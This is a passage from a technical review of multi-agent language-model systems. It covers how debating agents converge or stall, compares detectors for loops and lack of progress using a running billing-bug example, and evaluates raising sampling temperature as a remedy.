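### Positions that hardly move

Newer models don't necessarily converge, because they may barely change their answers. Qian had committees of two or three agents debate 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some committees used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, while others combined one of these with Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. At each turn, the agent received an instruction to be friendly or hostile, or no instruction about tone.

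Tone affected how often the agents reported strong agreement with one another, which they did in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, an agent chose the same answer at its last turn as before the debate. The agents in the hostile debates were arguing about details, though an operator might think they were reconsidering their views.

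These figures don't show that agents usually get stuck in a dispute. Even without an instruction about tone, the agents strongly agreed with most of the messages they answered, so many had little reason to change their opinions. Keeping an opinion also isn't a mistake when the question has no correct answer.

Qian also measured the probabilities that two of the models gave to their possible answers. After an objection, the probability of each model's existing answer stayed close to its maximum. But in 46 of 55 such cases, Qwen's rating of its own earlier reasoning fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree".

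Opinions collapsed in Fadel and colleagues' study but stayed the same in Qian's. This may be because Fadel's agents began with assigned opinions that the model might not otherwise express, so they could drift toward answers it favors. Qian's agents chose their own answers and so may have started where the model tends to end up. This explanation is tentative because the models and debate lengths also differed.

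### Debates that create disagreement

Discussion can also break up an existing majority. Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer medical questions, read one another's answers and revise once. The share of questions with no majority answer rose from 0.4% to 15.2% on 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and from 5.6% to 14.2% on 499 questions from MedThink-Bench.

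Some of these cases may not be real disagreements, because a final answer that a program can't read also counts against reaching a majority. After the debate, some agents did give replies with no recognisable reasoning. The group's accuracy hardly changed, with a gain of 0.4 points on MedQA and none on MedThink-Bench.

Agreement could also be shallow. In one case, three agents all recommended atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but gave incompatible accounts of how it works. Where a majority still agreed after debate, the debate had made their explanations less contradictory but also slightly less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. The drop in contradictions is uncertain because the count excludes questions without a majority. If the explanations for all of those questions were full of contradictions, including them would turn the drop into a rise.

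To make the agents engage with one another's reasons, Wang and Yang required them to support each claim with a named medical fact. During the debate, agents also had to agree with, dispute or extend a specific claim made by another agent. They could change their answers only if they saw a stronger reason or found an error in their own reasoning.

With these rules, only 0.4% of the MedQA questions had no majority after debate, and the agents' explanations became more similar. The rules added about 9% more text and no extra model calls. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower on both benchmarks, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so the rules helped the agents reach a majority without improving their answers. A fixed format may have helped simply by making the answers easier for a program to read.

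### Slowing the loss of viewpoints

Fadel and colleagues tested three ways to keep opinions from collapsing:

- *Private Anchor* has each agent write a private reply as well as a public one, and encourages it to rely on its own view.
- *Role-Grounding Reasoning* tells each agent to start from a concern specific to its role and not to treat agreement as a reason.
- *Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate* hides names, merges near-identical arguments and brings back arguments from a side that has almost vanished. Each agent answers twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and changes its position only if both answers move the same way.

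| Method | Average variance after ten rounds | Runs with more variance than ordinary discussion | Average round by which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.113 | – | 2.84 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 3.88 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 3.64 |
| Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 3.95 |

All three methods delayed the collapse by about one round, but none prevented it. Average variance started at 0.573, and even with the best method, the groups ended below the 0.324 that the solo agents kept. If a debate would otherwise run until the views merged, limiting the number of rounds would matter more than any of these methods.

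These topics have no correct answer, so more variance doesn't mean better answers. It could mean that the agents had become less responsive to good arguments. The model that scored the opinions also helped run Private Anchor and the order-balanced method, so the results for those two methods are not fully independent of the scoring model.

One step in the order-balanced method resembles injected diversity. When an agent with a definite opinion hasn't changed it for two rounds, a separate writer without a persona argues the opposite case, and the agent answers again. Fadel and colleagues suspect that this step helped keep the groups more moderate, but they tested the method only as a whole, so the effect of this step alone is unknown.

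## Detecting that a group has stopped making progress

An operator has to notice a stall while the agents are still running, usually without knowing the correct answer. A detector can use the agents' actions, the meaning of their messages, the activity inside the model, or the answers they give in each round. These kinds of evidence often conflict, which is easiest to see by applying them all to one example.

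Suppose the billing team still has nine failing tests. In each round the coder opens a file, the reviewer and the tester comment on it, and each agent names the cause it considers most likely. Nobody edits the program. The orchestrator runs the tests at the end of every round:

| Round | File opened | New idea in the discussion | Cause named by coder, reviewer, tester | Tests passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
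| 1 | Server settings | The server may be in the wrong time zone | zone, zone, rounding | 31 of 40 |
| 2 | Deployment log | The clocks may be an hour apart | zone, zone, zone | 31 of 40 |
| 3 | Calendar code | Daylight saving may have moved the offset | zone, zone, zone | 31 of 40 |
| 4 | Customer records | The date may change before the customer's midnight | zone, zone, zone | 31 of 40 |

### Calls, handoffs and the state of the task

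The cheapest detectors read the log of actions. Ordinary code can apply them without any extra model calls:

| Detector | When it raises an alarm | Result on the billing example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | After a fixed number of turns | Silent until the limit | Cuts off slow but useful work |
| Repeated call | The same call with the same arguments occurs three times | Silent, because the coder opens four different files | Flags a test that the team reruns after each edit |
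| State fingerprint | The task state is unchanged for three rounds | Alarm after round 4 | Flags a team that is still reading before its first edit |
| Handoff cycle | Work returns to an agent that already had it | Alarm at the start of round 2 | Flags ordinary review, in which work goes back to the coder |
| Waiting cycle | Agents form a closed chain in which each waits for the next | Silent, because nobody is waiting | Misses waits that the orchestrator has no record of |

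The usual default is to limit the number of turns. LangGraph, a framework for building agent programs, stops a run after 25 steps unless the developer changes the limit, according to Khan and Khan.

A *state fingerprint* is a short string that a program computes from the files, the test results and anything else that counts as the state of the task. If two fingerprints match, the states are almost certainly identical. Comparing each new fingerprint with all earlier ones, not just the last, also detects the rounding dispute, in which the code goes from version A to version B and back.

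The designer has to decide what goes into the fingerprint. If it includes a log file with timestamps, every fingerprint is new and the detector never raises an alarm. But if it leaves out the team's notes on which causes it has ruled out, a useful investigation looks like a stall. A test that passes at random can also mislead the detector, because the count may go from 31 to 32 and back without anybody having fixed anything. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, 2026) addresses how to decide when to stop if the checks are noisy.

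The waiting cycle is the only detector in the table that can identify a deadlock specifically. A handoff cycle is much weaker evidence, but the orchestrator can strengthen it by adding a fingerprint. If the ticket about the impossible invoice date returns to the coder unchanged, the handoffs made no progress on it.

Developers can also look for loops before any agent runs. Hou (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searches the dependency graphs of agent programs for cycles that have no effective limit.

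*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential design that combines a counter with a language model's judgement. An orchestrator agent directs four others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. Before each step, the orchestrator answers five questions, including whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress. A loop or a lack of progress adds one to a stall counter. In the experiments, the orchestrator drew up a new plan when the count exceeded two. This threshold gives the agents a chance to recover from small errors first, but the counter's reliability depends on the model's answers.

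Later systems simplified the design for narrower jobs. *AgentNLQ* (2026), which turns questions into database queries, describes Magentic-One's original two records as unnecessary overhead for a task with one clear test of success, whether the query runs and answers the question. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), ordinary code tracks the subtasks, checks each output and retries failures up to a fixed limit. The orchestrator needs no model calls because the order of the subtasks is known in advance, which is rarely true when agents are looking for a bug.

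### Finding bad cycles in 1,575 runs

How often are such alarms right? George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, built a stock-market assistant from a supervisor, a search agent and a stock agent. They recorded 1,575 runs, using 525 questions and three versions of the instructions. They labelled 57 runs as bad cycles, either because the run hit the framework's step limit or because an agent kept regenerating information it already had. They then compared four detectors:

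- The call-graph method counts how often each agent or tool calls another, and flags a run if one count is unusually high for that run.
- The call-sequence method looks for a series of at least three calls that recurs unusually often.
- The similarity method compares the outputs of calls that came from the same parent, and flags a run if two of them are nearly alike in meaning.
- The combined method applies the similarity check only to runs that the call-sequence method has flagged.

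*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of bad cycles that the detector finds. The last two columns are partly calculated from these rates:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Bad cycles found, of 57 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call graph | 5% | 44% | 25 | 525 |
| Call sequence | 30% | 88% | 50 | about 115 |
| Similarity | 16% | 91% | 52 | 267 |
| Combined | 62% | 86% | 49 | about 30 |

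Combining the methods removed about three quarters of the call-sequence method's false alarms and detected only one fewer bad cycle. It also saved computation, because only about a tenth of the runs needed the more compute-intensive similarity check. The paper's abstract makes the improvement look larger by comparing the combined method with the call-graph method, the weaker of the two structural methods.

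The similarity method often failed on price data. It used software designed to compare sentences, which can rate two companies' long tables of dates and prices as almost identical even when the prices are completely different. The method could therefore mistake the useful work of fetching both tables for repetition.

These results are probably optimistic, since George and colleagues report each method at the threshold that worked best on the same 1,575 runs. Some of the runs with bad cycles had hit the step limit, so that limit alone had caught them, although late. Overall accuracy is also misleading when stalls are rare. The combined method classified 98% of runs correctly, but a detector that never flagged a run would have scored 96%.

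The combined method's precision also depends on how common bad cycles are. It wrongly flagged about 2% of healthy runs. If only one run in a hundred contained a bad cycle, and the error rates stayed the same, about 70% of its alarms would be false.

This approach would probably miss the billing team's stall. The call-sequence method ignores call arguments, so it would detect the same series four times: the coder opens a file, the reviewer comments, the tester comments. The similarity check would then compare the outputs, but it would not flag the run as stalled because they cover four different files, with new ideas about each.

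### Comparing what the agents write

Detectors of meaning rely on an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions match and equals 1 when they are the same. If *e*ₜ is the list for the text in round *t*, the change since the previous round is

*d*ₜ = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁)

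A detector raises an alarm when this distance stays below a threshold for several rounds in a row. It needs only the messages or drafts and a small embedding model, which can run on the operator's own computer.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this rule on a writer agent and a critic agent that revised answers to questions about short passages. The rule stopped them after two consecutive distances below 0.06. For the yes-or-no question of whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the first draft had 16 words. The second had 82 and differed from the first by 0.144. The next two distances were 0.027 and 0.007, so the rule stopped the agents at round 4, by which time they had written 162 words.

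Shrivastava generated six rounds for each of 60 test questions and then applied different stopping rules to the same drafts. A language model scored quality from 0 to 1, based mainly on how relevant the answer was and how well the passages supported it. The sixth drafts averaged 0.670:

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
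| Always after one round | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always after three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Two small changes in a row | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| When the critic approves | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| Small changes, approval or no gain in quality | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The similarity rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a fixed limit of three rounds saved more and matched its quality. About 80% of the distances were below the threshold, so the rule worked much like a fixed limit. It also needed two distances, so it couldn't stop before round 3. Checking the quality of every draft used more than twice as many tokens as letting the system run, and waiting for the critic's approval saved no tokens.

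Keeping the first draft was the best simple choice. Shrivastava notes that these questions have short answers, so revision had little to add, and that longer writing tasks might give a different result. The last row suggests that many runs contained a better draft, though no detector found it. Some of this apparent improvement is probably noise, because the highest of six noisy scores tends to beat their average even if all six drafts are equally good.

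In the billing example, suppose the distances between the rounds are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.08. The rule does not flag a stall, because each new idea about time changes the text enough to exceed the threshold. A looser threshold of 0.15 would catch the stall, but it would also flag many useful revisions. For example, a coder who changes a tax rate from 1.9% to 19% may fix all nine tests and barely change the meaning of the surrounding text.

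The rule also misses loops with more than one step. In the rounding dispute, the team alternates between versions A and B, so the distance between consecutive texts stays large. Comparing each text with all the earlier ones would reveal the loop but would require more comparisons.

### Repetition that is only waiting

Suppose the coder has now fixed the billing program, and the tester starts a 40-minute run of the full tests on another machine. The tester asks for the status once a minute and gets the reply "running" each time. This is called *polling*, and it is the right thing to do here. But a repeated-call detector raises an alarm after three minutes, the fingerprint doesn't change, and the distance between consecutive replies is zero.

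Waiting longer before ending a run helps only up to a point. *OrcaLoca* (2025), a system that finds the code responsible for a software bug, ends a long search when consecutive observations have a cosine similarity above 0.97 for 15 steps. This rule is sensible for an agent that reads code, but it would end the tester's run after about 16 minutes of polling, with more than half of the tests' running time still to go.

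A better solution is for the tester to register what it is waiting for and when it expects a result. The orchestrator can then suspend the alarms until that deadline, or pause the tester and wake it when the job finishes. The deadline matters because a crashed job could report "running" forever. If the other machine reports how many tests it has finished, the orchestrator can add that number to the fingerprint and see progress. The wait isn't a deadlock, because the other machine isn't waiting for anyone on the team.

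A slow agent can also look stuck. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes running three models together on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The fastest model took about 6 seconds per round and the slowest about 371, and the slowest was not always the same model. A one-minute timeout would often have treated a model as stalled when it was still working.

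### A model that watches the agents

A language model can read the transcript and judge whether the agents are making progress, without a fixed definition of repetition. Khan and Khan tested such a watcher on a single agent running Google's Gemma 4 E4B. After every second step, a copy of the same model read the agent's last three steps and labelled them as looping, drifting, stuck or on track. If it found a problem, it added a short piece of guidance to the agent's context. The watcher took about 11% of the total running time.

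They also built a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The probe averages one layer's activations over the last ten tokens, estimates the probability that the reasoning has degraded, and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds 0.55. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe added no measurable running time. But it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide.

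The probe's best AUROC was 0.84, meaning it ranked a degraded step above a healthy one 84% of the time. That figure comes from 35 examples, only 10 of them degraded. The labels came from the watcher, so the probe learned to reproduce another detector's output rather than to recognise confirmed stalls. Khan and Khan also chose the best-scoring of four layers using those same examples. A second collection contained only three degraded steps, too few to calculate a score.

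The evidence that the agent recovered is weaker still. In a first trial on the liar paradox, one intervention by the watcher came with a fall in the overlap between the words of consecutive steps from 0.37 to 0.18. The agent also finished the task without help. The main trial covered six tasks, with three runs per task and condition. The table gives the difference in quality from an agent without a monitor, in standard deviations:

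| Task | Watching model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Startup design | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database decision | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | +0.77 | +0.73 |

The average gain was about 0.05 with the watcher and 0.47 with the probe. Most of the probe's gain came from the liar paradox task, and the gain on the other five tasks averaged only 0.16. With three runs per condition, one unusual run can produce differences of this size. Gemma also scored its own work, and quality sometimes held steady or rose when a monitor never intervened. Two smaller models showed no improvement in quality.

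Khan and Khan suggest using monitors for tasks that are open-ended or prone to loops, and leaving structured tasks alone. Their results for individual tasks don't support this. They report that the monitor produced an average gain of 0.37 on the two loop-prone puzzles, but the figures in their table average slightly below zero. For the probe on the two structured tasks at the bottom of the table, they report an average of zero, but the figures average 0.37. They also didn't confirm that an agent was stuck before helping it, so the trial didn't measure recovery from a stall.

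It is hard to predict whether a model monitoring the billing team would detect that every idea is about time or classify the team as on track because each round adds a new idea. Giving the model the test results would make the correct classification much easier.

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, used a watching model in debates. They were looking for *problem drift*, in which a debate moves away from the task and its answers get worse. With an answer key, they measured the change in each round as

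FOCUS = score of this round's answer − score of the previous round's answer

A debate has drifted if these changes add up to less than zero. For debates without an answer key, DRIFTJudge uses the model behind the agents to compare the solutions from two consecutive turns and decide whether the debate has drifted. Each comparison takes an extra model call, and the judge may make the same mistakes as the agents.

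In one study's main experiments, three agents with different expert personas, all running on Llama 3.1 70B, debated for seven rounds. Eight human experts then examined 170 debates that had drifted and found a lack of progress in 35% of them, making it the most common problem.

But a debate can stagnate without drifting. If the agents are wrong in all seven rounds, the score never falls and FOCUS is always zero. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 49.9% of debates were wrong in every round and 8.7% ended worse than they began, so even a perfect drift detector would miss most of the debates that needed help. On writing tasks, FOCUS can show drift when the text has not got worse. Between 54% and 70% of those debates scored lower at the end than after the first round, but the score compares wording with a reference text, so small, harmless changes can lower it.

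### Following the answers from round to round

If agents give short answers, a program can follow the answers and ignore the discussion. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, did this for pairs of agents on different models. The two agents first answer separately, and the system stops if they agree. Otherwise they debate, and after each round the program looks for two patterns, where A and B stand for the agents' answers:

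- *AB, BA, AB* is an exchange of answers. Each agent adopts the other's answer, so they still disagree.
- *AB, AB, AB* is what Liu and colleagues call a persistent deadlock. Both agents keep their answers. In the usual terms this is stagnation, since neither agent is waiting for the other.

The program keeps a counter for each pattern. For exchanges, let *x*ₜ be 1 if each agent's answer in round *t* is the other's previous answer, and 0 otherwise. The counter is then

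*E*ₜ = (*E*ₜ₋₁ + 1) × *x*ₜ

so it goes up by one with each exchange and returns to zero when the pattern breaks. The other counter works the same way for unchanged answers. When either reaches two, the program ends the debate and asks other agents to vote. The comparison costs nothing, but it requires answers that a program can match exactly.

In one of the paper's examples, two agents calculated how many hours a man spends writing letters each week. One answered 6 and the other 3, and neither changed its answer over two rounds, so the debate ended. Another example is meant to show an exchange, but as printed the agents swap answers once and then repeat them. Under the rule, that is one unchanged round, so the debate would continue.

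Agents can also change their answers in ways that fit neither pattern. On a question about telescopes, the pairs of answers were BD, DB, AD and CB. The agents weren't converging, but neither counter reached two, and the debate ran to its limit.

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of their stopping rules by removing them. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, average token use rose from 1,977 to 2,753 per question, and accuracy fell from 86.3% to 86.0%. On GPQA, the rules reduced token use by 11%, and accuracy was 2.5 points higher with them, a difference of five questions out of 198.

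The two counters can't explain most of the saving on MMLU. Debates had at most three rounds after the first answers, and a counter needs two rounds to reach its threshold, so it could save only one round. A counter ended the debate on at most 5.6% of the questions. For the average saving to reach 776 tokens per question, each of those debates would have had to save about 14,000 tokens, twice the total that such a debate used. The test therefore probably also turned off the rule that ends a debate when the agents agree.

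Ruan and colleagues consider a group finished, and accept its answer, once at least α agents have given that answer for β rounds in a row. In their example, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, and the correct answer is 13. A simple majority vote would accept 17. With α and β both set to two, the group continues, one agent finds its mistake, and the next answers are 13, 17 and 13. If 13 keeps its majority for one more round, the system accepts it.

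On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, accepting the first majority gave 85% accuracy. Requiring two rounds raised this to about 98%, and requiring three or four added time but no accuracy. Compared with a system that waited for every agent and used a fixed limit on rounds, the rule reduced tokens per problem by a factor of 4.4 on GSM8K but only 1.1 on olympiad problems. Its accuracy was within 2.5 points of that system's.

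Ruan and colleagues also prove that the quality of the accepted answers never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes that an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. This assumption seems not to hold in their own data, where Llama 3.1 8B solved 54% of the examination problems after reading DeepSeek-R1's solutions, although DeepSeek-R1 had solved 70% by itself.

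In the billing example, two agents blame the time zone in round 1 and all three do in round 2. Under this rule, the system would treat the stall as success, accepting that answer and ending the discussion with nine tests still failing.

### Measuring uncertainty at three levels

Counters react only to exact patterns. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, instead calculate how unsettled a debate is. For *N* agents, first answers in round 0 and *T* further rounds, they use three scores between 0 and 1:

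- *Within agents*: *U*intra = λ*F* + (1 − λ)*M*. *F* is the number of times agents change their answers after round 1, divided by *N*(*T* − 1). *M* is the share of agents whose last answer differs from their first. The weight λ is between 0 and 1.
- *Between agents*: *U*inter is the share of pairs of agents that disagree, averaged over all *T* + 1 rounds.
- *Whole system*: *U*sys = (*H* + *D* + *L*)/3. *H* = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *K* measures how evenly the final answers are spread, where *p* is the share of agents that give each answer and *K* is the number of different answers. *D* is 1 if any agent disagrees at the end and 0 otherwise. *L* is the share of agents whose removal would change the majority's answer.

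All three scores use only the agents' answers, so calculating them takes almost no compute. In debates between five different open models on GSM8K, the average *U*sys was 0.67 when the group was wrong and 0.09 when it was right. In tests with Qwen agents on three benchmarks, the correlation between *U*sys and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to −0.82. The other two scores had correlations of −0.62 to −0.71.

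*U*sys mostly separates unanimous groups from the rest. The score is 0 when all five agents agree. If one of them dissents, *H* is 0.72, *D* is 1 and *L* is 0, so the score rises to 0.57. This makes it useful for choosing which debates to check again. Using it as an alarm would still require a threshold, and we can't tell from a correlation how many alarms would be false.

The billing team looks very certain by these measures, although it had become unanimous about a diagnosis that nobody had tested. If round 1 is treated as the first answers, only the tester changes its answer, and with λ at one half, *U*intra and *U*inter are both 0.17 and *U*sys is zero.

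### Why stable answers can be wrong

How agents came to agree matters, because they can share a mistake or copy one another. Liu and colleagues' two agents were right 92% of the time when they independently gave the same MMLU answer, but only 64% of the time when they agreed after debating. The questions they debated were harder, so the debate may not have caused the difference, but an operator still can't give both kinds of agreement the same weight.

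Lasting agreement can't replace an outside check, as Becker and colleagues' debates on hard GPQA questions show. In 563 debates, the group was either right in all seven rounds or wrong in all seven, and it was right in only 40% of these debates. The groups that were always wrong may have switched between different wrong answers, so some may have been less stable than others.

### Saving tokens without restoring progress

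Many detectors are designed to end runs early, and researchers often judge them by how much this saves. *AgentStop* (2026) predicts which runs will fail, using signals such as the probabilities a model gives to its tokens. Ending those runs reduced wasted energy by 15–20% and lowered performance by less than 5%. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found opportunities to stop early in 11% of software repair tasks and reduced output tokens by 25%.

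These savings are useful, but stopping a run doesn't restore progress. Suppose a team repairs 60 of 100 programs and uses 100,000 tokens on each of the 40 failures. A detector that ends every failed run halfway saves two million tokens, but the team still repairs 60 programs. If the detector also ends three runs that would have succeeded, the team repairs 57. The team repairs more programs only if the orchestrator uses the saved tokens for something that works, such as another attempt.

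The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. About 30 of the combined cycle detector's 79 alarms were false. That would be acceptable if an alarm only prompted the tester to run one more check, but damaging if it deleted the team's work. For the billing team, the orchestrator could run a watching model with access to the test results after three unchanged fingerprints, and interrupt the agents only if that model also finds no progress. This would avoid some false alarms, but the watching model would never run if the agents stalled while making pointless edits, because each edit would change the fingerprint.

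## Raising the sampling temperature

When a detector raises an alarm, the orchestrator has to change something, and temperature is the easiest option because it is a single number sent with each call to the model. Raising it requires no new prompt, second model or extra tokens.

### How temperature changes a choice

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

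*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together but never change their order.

Suppose the coder in the billing team can either repeat its last action or do something else, and at temperature 1 it repeats itself with probability 0.95. The odds of a repeat are then 19 to 1. At temperature *T* the odds are 19 to the power 1/*T*, so at 1.5 they fall to about 7 to 1:

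| Temperature | Chance of repeating once | Chance of ten repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 97% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 27% |
| 2 | 81% | 13% |

Real actions consist of many tokens, and temperature affects each of them, but the direction of the effect is the same.

The table also assumes that the coder's tendency to repeat itself stays constant, but this tendency usually grows as a loop continues. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured this in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At the point in each cycle where the model came closest to leaving the loop, the median odds in favour of the repeated token rose from 1.4 to 1 in the second cycle to about 10 to 1 in the sixth and 38 to 1 in the twentieth. If the coder's chance of repeating itself has grown from 95% to 99% by the time the alarm goes off, a temperature of 1.5 only brings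 it back to about 95%. The same temperature increase therefore helps more early in a loop than late.

### Leaving a loop without making progress

Raising the temperature can get an agent out of a loop without leading it to a useful action. Suppose the coder's remaining 5% is split evenly among five other actions, one of which would fix the bug. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the chance of leaving the loop from 5% to 19%, but the chance of choosing the useful action rises only from 1% to 4%. Four out of five departures still lead to an action that doesn't fix the bug. This is why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap when a model has learned the useful step badly.

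Farid tested this remedy by raising GPT-2's temperature whenever a program detected a loop. Starting from a temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still more repetitive than nearly all human writing. Farid attributes the remaining repetition to the context, which changing the temperature does not alter. Using a temperature of 0.8 from the start worked much better and made 82% of the texts coherent, but fewer than 25% were coherent at either 0.6 or 0.9.

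Agents that take actions can also repeat themselves less without completing more tasks. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) tested agents built on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. Lower temperatures led to more repeated actions in 21 of 24 comparisons. But in one household simulation, one method repeated fewer actions than another and also completed fewer tasks.

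Too much randomness can stop an agent from working at all, because one garbled command may end a long job. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), agents running Qwen3.5-9B tried to fix 100 software issues at temperature 2. With top-p sampling, a common rule that keeps the most likely tokens up to a set total probability, their commands became nonsense within a few turns and they fixed none. Two larger Qwen models also fixed none under that rule, but fixed 72% and 58% of issues under a stricter rule that discards tokens scoring too far below the best one. An operator who raises the temperature sharply should therefore also check the sampling rule.

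### Agents that loop in a terminal

In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues looked for a warning sign that appears before an agent starts to loop. They studied single agents working through a computer's command line and measured the *entropy* of each action, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to do next. Tang and colleagues' score for unsettled debates also uses entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, to measure the spread of the final answers. Without that scaling, an even choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. The coder's choice in the example has an entropy of 0.29 bits when the coder repeats itself with probability 0.95, and 0.08 bits when that probability is 0.99.

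Entropy began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the agents started repeating themselves. The researchers' detector uses a statistical test to compare an agent's recent entropy with a baseline from loop-free behaviour. *TIDE* (2026) also found remarkably low entropy in steps within loops. However, an agent that is polling a long test run or doing routine work well should also have low entropy, because it is nearly certain of its next action. Measuring entropy also requires token probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

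Duan and colleagues then compared two remedies, adjusting the temperature as the agent worked and replacing its long history with a summary. These are the shares of runs that looped:

| Model | No remedy | Adaptive temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Raising the temperature prevented slightly more loops than summarizing did, but most of the runs that would have looped still did. The researchers nevertheless prefer summaries, because summaries preserved accuracy better in strong models. That fits Farid's explanation, since a summary removes the repeated text from the context. In a group, every agent that reads the shared record would need to read the summary instead, or the repetition could return through another agent's messages.

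### Debate against working alone

Debating agents rarely need help to say something new, but they may all settle on the same wrong answer. To judge whether a higher temperature prevents this, we first need to know what the debate contributes. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared a debate among ten copies of a model with ten copies that corrected themselves alone.

In both the debate and self-correction conditions, the agents answered independently, revised their answers twice and then voted. Each debating agent saw the other nine agents' answers, along with their stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a further control, agents saw other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone changed the results.

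One task was GSM-Hard, which consists of school maths problems with unusually large numbers. The other, MMLU-Hard, was a set of 100 questions on college physics, college maths, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and the other models answered 100. Every condition ran three times at a temperature of 0.4:

| Task and model | One agent | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Tokens per problem, debate | Tokens per problem, self-correction |
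|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
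| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction was more accurate than debate in all six cases, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because every agent had to read the responses of nine others. Letting Qwen's agents read only two or four peers reduced debate's token use but never made it more accurate than self-correction. Reasoning about different problems helped Qwen more than other agents' reasoning about the problem it was solving.

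A larger model didn't solve the problem. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-32B reached 96.5% agreement on GSM-Hard, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Debate gave the correct answer 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.0% for self-correction. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, did slightly better with debate than with self-correction on MMLU-Hard (90% against 87%) and slightly worse on GSM-Hard.

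### The same debates at a higher temperature

Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the Qwen2.5-7B experiments at a temperature of 0.7. Agreement here is the share of agents that gave the most common answer:

| Measure | MMLU-Hard, 0.4 | MMLU-Hard, 0.7 | GSM-Hard, 0.4 | GSM-Hard, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, round 1 | 87.2% | 84.1% | 58.4% | 49.5% |
| At least one agent right, round 1 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 39.7% | 43.7% |
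| Agreement, round 3 | 90.1% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Conformity, round 3 | 85.5% | 80.9% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| Accuracy of debate | 60.7% | 61.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy of self-correction | 66.7% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 60.7% |

As intended, the higher temperature made the agents disagree more in the first round, and the share of problems that at least one of them got right rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. But debate accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 1 point, which is within what chance could produce. On GSM-Hard, discussion also reduced the added disagreement from 8.9 points in round 1 to 1 point by round 3. On MMLU-Hard, the added disagreement was small from the start and hardly shrank.

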